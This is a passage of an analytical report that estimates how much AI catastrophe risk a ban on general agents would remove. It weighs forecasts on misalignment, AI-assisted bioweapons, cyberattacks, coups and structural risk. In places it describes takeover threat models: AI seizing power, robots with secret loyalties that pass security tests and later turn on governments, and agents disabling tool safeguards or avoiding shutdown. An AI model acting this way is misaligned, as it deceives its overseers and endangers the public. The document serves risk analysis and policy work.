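In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years from each of several causes. He gave unaligned AI about 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics about 1 in 30. The two figures are reasonably comparable because they come from one person and concern the same outcome and period. But the pandemic figure isn't an estimate of AI risk, because people can engineer a pandemic without AI and Ord didn't say how much AI would contribute.

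If AI accounts for a fraction *f* of the pandemic risk, the two AI risks add up to 10 + 3.3*f* per cent, and unaligned AI's share is 10 divided by that sum. The share is 100 per cent if AI accounts for none of the pandemic risk, 86 per cent if it accounts for half and 75 per cent if it accounts for all of it. On Ord's numbers, misuse of this kind is therefore at most a quarter of the combined AI risk, even if every engineered pandemic needs AI. A pandemic that an unaligned AI releases to wipe out humanity counts towards the 10 per cent for unaligned AI.

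Ord also gave about 1 in 50 to other dangers of human origin and 1 in 30 to unforeseen ones. If AI were behind all of those too, unaligned AI would still make up 54 per cent of the total. That assumption is extreme, so the figure is useful as a lower limit. His estimates date from before chatbots could give anyone advice on biology, so *f* is probably higher now than it would have seemed then. They also allow for the efforts he expected humanity to make, so they are not a clean baseline for judging a ban.

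Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has argued that AI-enabled coups should be considered alongside misalignment as a risk. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces them as a risk that "could be comparably important". Davidson reasons that in both cases someone develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it. He thinks similar methods could work for seizing a country or the world, and that anyone wanting to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

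Davidson also thinks that coups are much more neglected than AI takeover. He compares the importance of the two risks, not their probability, so his comparison doesn't give either one's share of the total. A reader who assumed they were equally likely, and ignored all other risks, would attribute half of the total to misalignment, while most discussions of takeover attribute all of it. This would barely change the share that depends on general agents, since both scenarios require superhuman AI that can act. It would matter more to someone choosing between a ban and more alignment research, because alignment research can't stop a coup.

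### Bare totals

The most publicised estimates, known as p(doom), are usually not broken into parts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several. Elon Musk has said around 20 per cent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, would only say that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". At most, these figures can serve as the total in a calculation, and some may not even be totals. Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20 per cent, but the risks he lists in the same post add up to 44, and the 20 matches only his figure for AIs that want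 to eliminate humanity.

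## How much misuse, accident and structural risk needs a general agent

Knowing that misuse makes up a third of someone's risk estimate doesn't tell us how much of that third a ban on general agents would remove. The missing number is the dependence factor, which is the fraction of the risk from one source that would not arise without general agents. If *R* is the risk from a source when general agents are legal, and *R*₀ is the risk from that source when everyone obeys a ban on them, the dependence factor is

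*d* = (*R* − *R*₀) / *R*.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 4 per cent and attributes three of those four points to attackers using general agents (the numbers are invented). Her factor looks like 0.75. But a few attackers who couldn't get an agent would succeed with a chatbot or a specialised tool instead. If they accounted for one of the three points, the risk under the ban would be 2 per cent and the factor would be 0.5.

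Nobody has observed a world with such a ban, so a single value would look more certain than it is. Each source therefore gets a low value and a high one. The low value counts only harm that seems impossible without general agents. The high value adds harm that narrower systems could cause in principle but probably wouldn't. The values below are judgements, and readers can replace them with their own.

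### Misalignment

The factor for misalignment is 1 because the definition covers only harm from general agents that pursue unintended goals. The factor for the unsorted row is 0 because that row holds misbehaving narrow systems and agents below skilled human level, which the baseline rule permits.

Published estimates for "misaligned AI" don't always follow this definition. If a forecaster gives it 10 points and one of those is for a specialised hacking agent that escapes its makers' control, a ban would remove only nine. The factor would also be below 1 for a rule that applied only to superintelligence.

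### Biological attacks

Researchers have studied AI-assisted biological attacks more closely than most other kinds of AI misuse. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

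The 0.3 per cent mostly reflects what people could do without AI, so the extra 1.2 percentage points are the better measure of AI risk. A chatbot could account for the whole increase, because the virologists' test consists of questions and a system that only answers questions can pass it.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only lone attackers and uses a simple model built from past cases and expert judgement. It gives an annual epidemic risk of 0.15 per cent, which rises to 1.0 per cent if AI lets another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million for each extra epidemic. An epidemic of that size would pass the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths but fall far short of the tenth of humanity that the forecasting tournament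 required. The assumption is again about how much help people get, without specifying what kind of system provides it.

Both estimates depend on good advice leading to success in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025 with their safety filters switched off. The core tasks were completed by 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

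The group that had chatbots did better on four of the trial's five individual tasks, and the average improvement in a pooled analysis was about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect from mid-2025 chatbots unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst case, because newer models and tools that automate laboratory work could help more.

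Most forecasters had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 of them before the results were out, and the median prediction for the language-model group was 27 per cent. After seeing the results, the median forecaster lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that language models made success five times as likely. Forecasters didn't expect such a result soon, as their median predictions for the language-model group were 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

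These answers suggest that the earlier figure of 1.5 per cent was too high, even in the forecasters' own judgement. Williams and colleagues found that language models had already matched the virologists, which their median respondent hadn't expected until after 2030. If the experts' conditional forecasts had been right, the annual risk would by then have been near 1.5 per cent, but the later survey's starting estimate was 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak.

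If chatbots help novices so little, the risk from AI-enabled epidemics may be small, or it may come mainly from systems that do the work themselves, which would raise the dependence factor. Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents can already take the first steps in using specialised biological software. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that agents consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented procedures, but were less consistent on tasks that needed creativity and could not complete the whole process.

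The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body, which helped to fund Hong's trial, expects the greatest change from combining agents with biological tools. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says the combination may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. Agents could run tools that would otherwise take years of training to use, and they may ignore or disable the tools' safeguards. The security non-profit NTI (2026) reports that coding agents have already opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. But an agent needn't be general, in the sense used here, to create these risks. A ban on general agents would still allow one that can run biology software but can't do most other skilled jobs.

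Narrow tools also pose risks. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools that rated 13 "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", for case-by-case review. The ratings describe what the tools could be misused for, so they can't be converted into a probability of attack. A National Academies report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), stresses that current biological models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease.

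*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. Several thought general models increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while others focused on narrow design tools, which may increase the damage that skilled attackers can do. The factor therefore depends on the threshold of harm. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people might need only a known pathogen and a competent amateur, but one that kills a tenth of humanity would probably need skilled attackers and better design, which narrow tools could provide.

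The biological factor can be estimated by multiplying the share of the added risk that needs a system that acts by the share of that portion that needs a general agent rather than a weaker or specialised one. Someone who thinks chatbots and design tools cause most of the added risk might choose 0.2 and 0.5, which gives 0.1. Someone who takes the laboratory trial as a sign that advice isn't enough might choose 0.5 and 0.8, which gives 0.4.

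Other measures could remove much of this risk without a ban on agents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against misuse, and suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. That would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. RAND's proposals, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), include controls on biological tools and datasets, which a narrow-only rule would not restrict.

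### Cyberattacks

Martin names cyberattacks and biological weapons as the most worrying near-term uses of AI because they depend mainly on software and can spread easily to more attackers. There are few forecasts on which to base a factor. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which did not use AI, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost an estimated 10 billion dollars, a tenth of the Delphi study's financial threshold. A narrow hacking program might be enough to automate such attacks, which could make them cheaper and more frequent.

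The case that an attacker needs a general agent is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because an agent can carry out a whole cyberattack without any physical work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on general models. A system trained only for hacking might not match them, since an attacker also has to read documents, understand how an organisation works and improvise when something fails. If it did match them, the baseline rule would permit it as a narrow system. A range of 0.1 to 0.6 seems fair for the share of cyber risk that needs a general agent. Cyberattacks would count for little at high thresholds of harm, because they could kill millions only by bringing down something like a power grid or a nuclear warning system.

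### Coups

In 2025, Davidson and his Forethought colleagues based an argument about coups on the fact that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. In March 1920, troops led by right-wing officers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. An AI workforce loyal to Kapp could have run the ministries without the civil servants, but only general agents could replace so many kinds of people.

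AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* applies similar reasoning to terrorists, who can recruit only the tiny fraction of talented people who share their aims. This would no longer limit them if money could buy skilled work for any purpose. AI Impacts thinks such arguments raise the chance of disaster, "but not massively".

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could make coups easier, and two of them have versions that don't need general agents. Leaders could replace government and military staff with AI systems loyal only to them, which seems to need general agents. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later turn on the government, and those robots would only need to be able to fight. A small group could also gain exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion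 or weapons development, and a system that only answers questions might supply some of that.

Narrow systems could also let plotters succeed with fewer accomplices. If a coup needs 10,000 loyal soldiers, and drones let each soldier do the work of ten, the plotters need only 1,000 (invented numbers). Surveillance could then make it dangerous for officials to go on strike. Martin doubts that AI would cause permanent worldwide totalitarianism and thinks a modest increase in authoritarian rule is more likely. For coups that do become permanent, the assumed share of risk that needs a general agent is 0.6 if narrow systems are sometimes enough and 0.95 if they rarely are.

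The overall factor for misuse depends on what share of misuse is coups. The table shows two assumed mixtures. Each cell is a pathway's share of misuse multiplied by that pathway's factor.

| Pathway | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065 | 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Cyberattack | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Coup | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
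| All misuse | 0.225 | 0.695 |

The rounded range is 0.2 to 0.7. Coups account for about two thirds of the total in both cases, so a forecaster who doesn't count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe should use a figure much closer to the biological one.

### Accidents

Narrow software can already cause large accidents without anything like a general agent. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, which helped a local failure grow into a blackout affecting about 50 million people. In May 2010, automated trading helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares, though prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

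The blackout fell far short of a million deaths. A financial collapse could more easily pass a threshold set in dollars, since lasting losses of $100 billion are small for a stock market, but would be very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. At the highest thresholds, the most worrying narrow accident is probably one in military command. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system that could do nothing but pass such warnings straight to launch crews could start a nuclear war. Martin places automated command among the intermediate-term risks, after cyberattacks and biological weapons.

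General agents would add other kinds of accident. If thousands of organisations put the same agent in charge of their operations, one flaw could make them all fail together, and operators might no longer know how to take over. A ban would prevent this, but companies would still automate with narrow software, which has its own faults. The risk from that software belongs in *R*₀ and lowers the factor.

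AI Impacts raises the possibility of accidents with new weapons or hazardous technologies that AI helps invent. Inventing them would probably need a general agent if the AI designed and ran its own experiments, but not if a biologist used a design tool. The biological forecasts may already include some of this risk, because Parry and colleagues count laboratory leaks as "human-caused" outbreaks.

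A factor of 0.1 fits someone who thinks accidental nuclear war accounts for most catastrophic accident risk. A factor of 0.5 fits someone who expects society to hand its vital systems to general agents and thinks only failures on that scale could be catastrophic.

### Structural risk

Martin describes three ways in which AI could cause or worsen a great-power war. It could make the future seem all-or-nothing, so that a country that fears losing the race to general AI takes greater risks. It could speed up the invention of weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. It could also automate military systems so far that they miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence. A ban on general AI would end the race but leave automated military systems in place. Whether it would prevent faster weapons invention depends on whether that takes research agents or only better design tools. If the three were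 equally likely, a ban would remove between a third and two thirds of the war risk.

Among the slower structural risks, gradual disempowerment mostly needs general agents, but personalised propaganda, or a technology monopoly that uses its profits to fight regulation, needs only narrow systems or chatbots. Martin considers this kind of decay plausible but sees no obvious path from it to an existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons. If that is right, the narrow forms of decay make up less of the risk when only very large harms are counted, and the factor rises.

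A ban could also create structural risk. In one of Martin's scenarios, governments set up surveillance that is necessary to stop people from using dangerous AI, and it grows into permanent control. Enforcing a worldwide ban on general agents might require such surveillance, so *R*₀ could include a danger that *R* doesn't. This is a reason to keep the low value well below what sorting the scenarios alone would suggest.

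A range of 0.3 to 0.8 for the share of risk that needs a general agent covers most of these views. The share would be close to 1 under Critch's account, in which everything starts with AGI, and near the bottom of the range under Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative collapse, which narrower systems could also cause.

### Low and high values for each source

Scenarios that forecasters leave under "other" also need a factor. Martin found that respondents to the 2020 survey described failures of automated infrastructure, slow erosion of values and institutions, and AI systems that met their stated goals but caused harm nobody foresaw. Some of these could happen with narrow systems, while the variations on AI takeover need general agents. The factor ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 because so little is known about this category.

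The less capable someone thinks chatbots and narrow tools are, the higher the values they will tend to choose for misuse, accidents and structural risk alike. The low values are more suitable for estimates that run only to 2030, since general agents may not exist for much of that period.

| Source | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
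| Misalignment | 1 | 1 | True by definition | True by definition | None needed, if the estimate uses the same definition |
| Misuse | 0.2 | 0.7 | Chatbots, narrow tools and limited agents are enough for most attacks | Advice alone achieves little, and coups make up half of misuse | Weak: forecasts, one small trial of mid-2025 chatbots, and argument about coups |
| Accident | 0.1 | 0.5 | Narrow software can fail in power grids, markets and military command | Only general agents would control enough systems at once | Very weak: failures of ordinary software, and scenarios |
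| Structural risk | 0.3 | 0.8 | Surveillance, drones and automated command don't need general agents | The race to general AI and the replacement of workers do | Very weak: scenarios and argument |
| Narrow systems and limited agents with unintended goals | 0 | 0 | The rule permits them | The rule permits them | None needed |
| Unnamed scenarios | 0.2 | 0.8 | Some involve infrastructure or slow social decay | Some are variations on AI takeover | Almost none: written comments from one survey |

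## Calculating the covered share under different views of AI risk

To get the covered share, multiply each source's share of the total risk by its dependence factor and add up the results:

*C* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *s* is a source share, so together they must add up to 1, and each *d* is the dependence factor for the same source. The amount of risk a narrow-only rule removes is then

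risk removed = *P* × *C* × *k*,

where *P* is the total probability of catastrophe without the rule and *k* measures how well people keep it. *P* has to cover the same outcome and period as the shares.

Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10 per cent and attributes half of it to misalignment, 20 per cent to misuse, 5 per cent to accidents and 25 per cent to structural risk. Multiplying these shares by the low factors (1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3) gives 50, 4, 0.5 and 7.5, for a covered share of 62 per cent. A rule that everyone obeyed would therefore remove 6.2 of the 10 percentage points. If the rule prevented only half of the harm it was meant to prevent (*k* = 0.5), it would remove 3.1.

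*k* can be much lower than the proportion of developers who comply. If 99 laboratories comply and the hundredth builds an agent that takes over the world, *k* is close to zero for misalignment. For coups it could even be negative, because a government that secretly kept its agents while everyone else gave theirs up would have an advantage it lacks today. If *k* differs between sources of risk, each product needs to be multiplied by its own *k* before the products are added. The covered shares below assume perfect compliance.

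### Three profiles

A profile is one person's set of source shares. The three in the table are illustrative, chosen to span the range of published views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly splits total risk into four components and chooses values that fit named experts' published figures. It calls the results "rough numerical guesses", and the same applies to the profiles here.

| Profile | Misalignment | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk | Covered share |
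|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover-centred | 85% | 7% | 1% | 7% | 89–96% |
| Mixed | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 62–87% |
| Misuse- and power-centred | 15% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 36–78% |

The lower end of each range uses the low factors and the upper end uses the high ones. The two ends differ by about half of the risk that doesn't come from misalignment, because the low and high factors for the other three sources are 0.4 or 0.5 apart. The difference is 7 percentage points for the takeover-centred profile, 25 for the mixed one and 42 for the misuse- and power-centred one.

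For someone with the takeover-centred profile, the covered share therefore depends little on how much a chatbot helps a terrorist. Moving the misuse factor from 0.2 to 0.7 changes her answer by only 3.5 points. The misalignment factor matters most, and it equals 1 only because the baseline rule forbids every general agent. If she thinks a quarter of the misalignment risk comes from agents at roughly human level, and the rule starts only at superintelligence, her covered share falls to between 67 and 75 per cent with the other factors unchanged.

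With the misuse- and power-centred profile, the covered share depends heavily on which factors are used. Misuse and structural risk each account for 20 points of the 42-point range, and accidents for the other two. Using the high factor for misuse and the low one for structural risk gives 56 per cent, and so does the reverse. Someone with this profile could nearly halve the range by settling on a factor for either misuse or structural risk, and the more useful one to settle is probably whichever she knows more about.

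The ends of the ranges assume that all the factors are low together or high together. That would exaggerate the uncertainty if the factors were unrelated, but they partly depend on the same belief about how much people can do with narrow tools and chatbots. Both ends are also worth publishing. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends asking analysts how strong the evidence is for a risk and, separately, how strong it is against. Its belief measure counts only the evidence in favour, while its plausibility measure counts everything that the evidence doesn't rule out. The low and high dependence factors are a rough version of the same idea, and a wide gap between them means that little is known.

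None of the three profiles includes unnamed scenarios, to which safety researchers surveyed in 2020 gave about a fifth to a quarter of the probability. If these scenarios make up 20 per cent of the mixed profile, with their factors of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other shares shrink in proportion, the covered share becomes 54 to 85 per cent. This lowers the low end by 8 points and barely changes the high end.

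The later write-up of the 2020 survey gave 49 per cent to takeover, 26 per cent to war and misuse together, and 25 per cent to everything else. Under the formula, splitting the 26 per cent evenly between misuse and structural risk, which is a guess, gives a covered share of roughly 60 to 90 per cent. That is close to the result for the mixed profile, although few individual respondents held a mixed view.

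### Two groups of real forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

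The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The organisers defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below one trillion dollars a year for a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count.

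A survey during the project also asked how AI might cause extinction by 2100. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People cause it by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Adding medians is risky, but it gives a rough profile. The concerned group's answers sum to 15.5 per cent, of which misuse is about 3 per cent. The sceptics' answers sum to 0.06 per cent, and misuse makes up half of that. The sceptics' split is less reliable because it depends on differences of one or two hundredths of a percentage point.

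Calculating the covered shares from these answers requires two further judgements. The factor for extinction that an AI causes unintentionally could be anything from 0.1 to 1, because the cause could be a plain malfunction or a side effect of an agent's pursuit of its goal, which would count as misalignment. The misuse factor should be the one for biological attacks, 0.1 to 0.4, because a coup that leaves people alive isn't extinction. The covered share is then 80 to 98 per cent for the concerned group and 40 to 70 per cent for the sceptics. The two groups' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 250, while the shares of it that a ban would address differ by a factor of about one and a half to two.

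The sceptics' profile changes when the outcome is broader than extinction. When the organisers asked about misuse of AI causing a large drop in human well-being by 2100, the median sceptic gave 4 per cent and the median concerned participant gave 2 per cent. The sceptics' figure was more than a hundred times their estimate for extinction through misuse. Their profile for "AI catastrophe" therefore depends on whether the term includes a large drop in well-being that humanity survives.

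### Averaging people who disagree

Averaging forecasters' takeover shares gives each forecaster equal weight, which matters more the further apart their total risk estimates are. In an invented example, one forecaster puts the total risk at 50 per cent and attributes 90 per cent of it to takeover, while another puts it at 1 per cent and attributes 10 per cent of it to takeover. Their average takeover share is 50 per cent, but takeover makes up 88 per cent of their average total risk (22.55 of 25.5 percentage points).

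To estimate how much risk a rule would remove, a government that finds the two forecasters equally credible should multiply each one's total risk estimate by their covered share and average the two products.

The worst mistake is to average the totals, average the shares and then multiply the two averages. Here that would give 25.5 times 0.5, or about 12.8 points, but the two forecasters' takeover risks average 22.55 points. The mistake is easy to make with published surveys because they usually report the two averages separately.

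When risks are averaged, the more worried person's estimates almost entirely determine the covered share. In the adversarial collaboration, intentional extinction makes up 77 per cent of the concerned group's summed risk and 33 per cent of the sceptics'. The average of the two shares is 55 per cent, whereas pooling the risks gives 77 per cent, the same as the concerned group's share alone. Pooling is correct if the concerned group's totals deserve as much credence as the sceptics', but many readers will doubt that they do. With groups this far apart, it's more informative to publish both covered shares, each beside its own total, than to combine them.

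### Removing one risk leaves people exposed to the others

The formula for risk removed also needs a correction when the total is large. Christiano's total of 46 per cent, which Young reproduces, consists of 22 points for AI takeover and 24 for everything else, so removing takeover seems to cut the total nearly in half.

But the 22 worlds in every 100 that a takeover would have ruined would still face war, permanent dictatorship and the other risks. Among the 78 worlds without a takeover, 24 go wrong, which is about 31 per cent. If these 22 worlds go wrong at the same rate, about seven of them are ruined anyway, and the total risk falls only from 46 to about 31 per cent. Removing takeover therefore removes about a third of the risk, although takeover made up nearly half of it.

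In general, if *C* is the covered share and *P* the original total, the total after a perfectly kept rule is

*P*′ = *P*(1 − *C*) / (1 − *PC*).

The correction is small for people who see little risk. With a covered share of 62 per cent, the low end of the mixed profile, a perfect rule removes 61 or 62 per cent of the risk if the total is 2 per cent, 59 per cent if it is 10 per cent, and only 47 per cent if it is 46 per cent.

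The correction can be very large for the most pessimistic forecasters. Critch attributed 35 of the 85 percentage points in his estimate to losing control of an early AGI and 50 to a later handover of the economy to machines. Of the 65 worlds in 100 that avoid the first problem, 50 still end badly. At that rate, solving the first problem alone would lower his total from 85 to about 77 per cent. Removing loss of control, which makes up 41 per cent of his risk, would therefore cut the risk by less than a tenth.

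The assumption of equal rates could be wrong in either direction. The worlds that suffer a takeover might be reckless ones that would also handle other dangers badly. If all of them would meet some other disaster without a takeover, Christiano's total would stay at 46%. But a world capable of preventing takeovers might be unusually competent. If the worlds saved from a takeover also avoided the other dangers, the total would drop to 24%. The figure of 31% is a reasonable default between those limits.

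Subtracting only the takeover risk also comes closer to describing a world that has solved alignment than one that has banned general agents. Christiano's other 24 points all fall within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete. A narrow-only rule would forbid such AI, so it would remove some of those points too. If the structural factors of 0.3 to 0.8 apply to them, the covered share is 63 to 90 per cent. After the correction, the rule removes between 48 and 82 per cent of the risk, lowering the total from 46 per cent to between 24 and 8 per cent.

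The correction works only for estimates that assign each catastrophe to a single cause, as Christiano's do, and not for a list of overlapping risks like the one in the 2025 Delphi study.

### Why people hold such different profiles

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists timelines, the difficulty of alignment and the quality of governance among the judgements behind a person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues found similar disagreements, and another about whether even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill every living human. That last disagreement explains less of the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups than one might expect, because their median estimates for AI killing at least 60 per cent of humanity within five years were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

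The dispute about speed is mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups saw about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They also saw a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group.

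Someone who expects this kind of delay has fewer years before 2100 in which a takeover could happen, so the dangers of today's tools make up more of the total. The two groups' estimates are closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The concerned group gave 35 per cent for the years before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6 per cent for those years, 12 per cent for the following century and 20 per cent for the rest. A temporary rule, such as the 20-year first phase of *A Narrow Path*, would therefore cover only about a quarter of the years before 2100, where the concerned group puts most of its risk, and a fiftieth of the thousand years over which the sceptics spread theirs.

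Views on alignment have a more direct effect on the misalignment share. Sceptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which require getting rid of people, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways of achieving anything. Some expected that systems trained on human data would pick up human values. Concerned participants replied with the instrumental convergence argument. They also worried that a system might learn a safe goal in training and pursue a different one in new circumstances.

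In one of the project's forecasting questions, the concerned group's median would drop from 25 to 2 per cent if, by 2030, experts of their own choosing agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment. Taken at face value, 23 of the 25 points depend on alignment being unsolved, which puts this group close to the takeover-centred profile. Both groups gave such a solution a 5 per cent chance, but the sceptics said it wouldn't change their estimate. The forecasts were meant to take about ten minutes, and a world that had solved alignment would probably be doing well in other ways too, so 23 points is likely somewhat too high.

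Trust in institutions can change a profile in opposite directions. Some people, including many of the sceptics, trust governments and companies to notice warning signs and react, which lowers their estimates for misalignment and accidents. One sceptic wrote, "Humans will react to growing potential threat." Estimates for misuse and structural risk are higher among people who fear that governments and companies might use AI to seize power or entrench themselves. Someone who believes that states are both competent and ruthless will end up with something like the misuse- and power-centred profile.

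These disputes reflected a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics preferred to ask how often predictions of that sort had come true. One participant described the two habits as "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. As an invented example, suppose an argument has five steps, each with a probability of 80 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 33 per cent. A sceptic who lists five things that must go wrong gets a 33 per cent chance of disaster, while a concerned person who lists five things that must go right gets a 33 per cent chance of survival, and so a 67 per cent chance of disaster. The estimates differ because the sceptic treats survival as the default and the concerned person treats disaster as the default.

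Evidence from the next few years may not settle this disagreement. The best question the participants found for narrowing it was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close about 5 per cent of the gap between the median pair of opponents. The forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4's release, and some participants have probably changed their minds since.

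Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the "tool" cluster tended to want general AI sooner and to think catastrophic risks were overstated.

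Field's two clusters correspond closely to the columns that matter for a narrow-only rule. Someone who thinks general AI will stay a tool has little reason to expect much risk from misalignment, and any remaining worry is about the people who use it. Several written comments in the survey fit this pattern. One respondent thought unethical corporations were a more pressing danger than an evil AI, and another objected to the focus on rogue AI when fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons could do slow cumulative damage. But Field didn't ask respondents to divide their risk by source, so the link between cluster and risk profile is an inference.

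Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems as they outgrow their overseers), 15 per cent thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. These are correlations, and some are weak. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation of −0.23 explains only about 5 per cent of the variation. People who already fear AI may be more likely to read about it. About one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the few safety researchers who did came from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

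The adversarial collaboration counts against Field's explanation. Its sceptics read the arguments, could summarise them well and discussed them for weeks with people who believed them, yet their median estimate hardly changed. The views of Field's respondents also changed little after they read a short passage, though that is a weak test. Unfamiliarity may explain why many machine-learning researchers have never formed a view, but not why well-informed people hold opposite views.

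Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is more about facts than values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments of leading optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concluded that they differ mainly over causes and forecasts, and over what intelligence and control are. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the finding is consistent with the adversarial collaboration. Disagreements about facts also fit the calculation, because source shares and dependence factors are claims about what would happen. Values matter mainly in deciding which outcomes count as catastrophes, for instance whether a permanent but comfortable dictatorship does.

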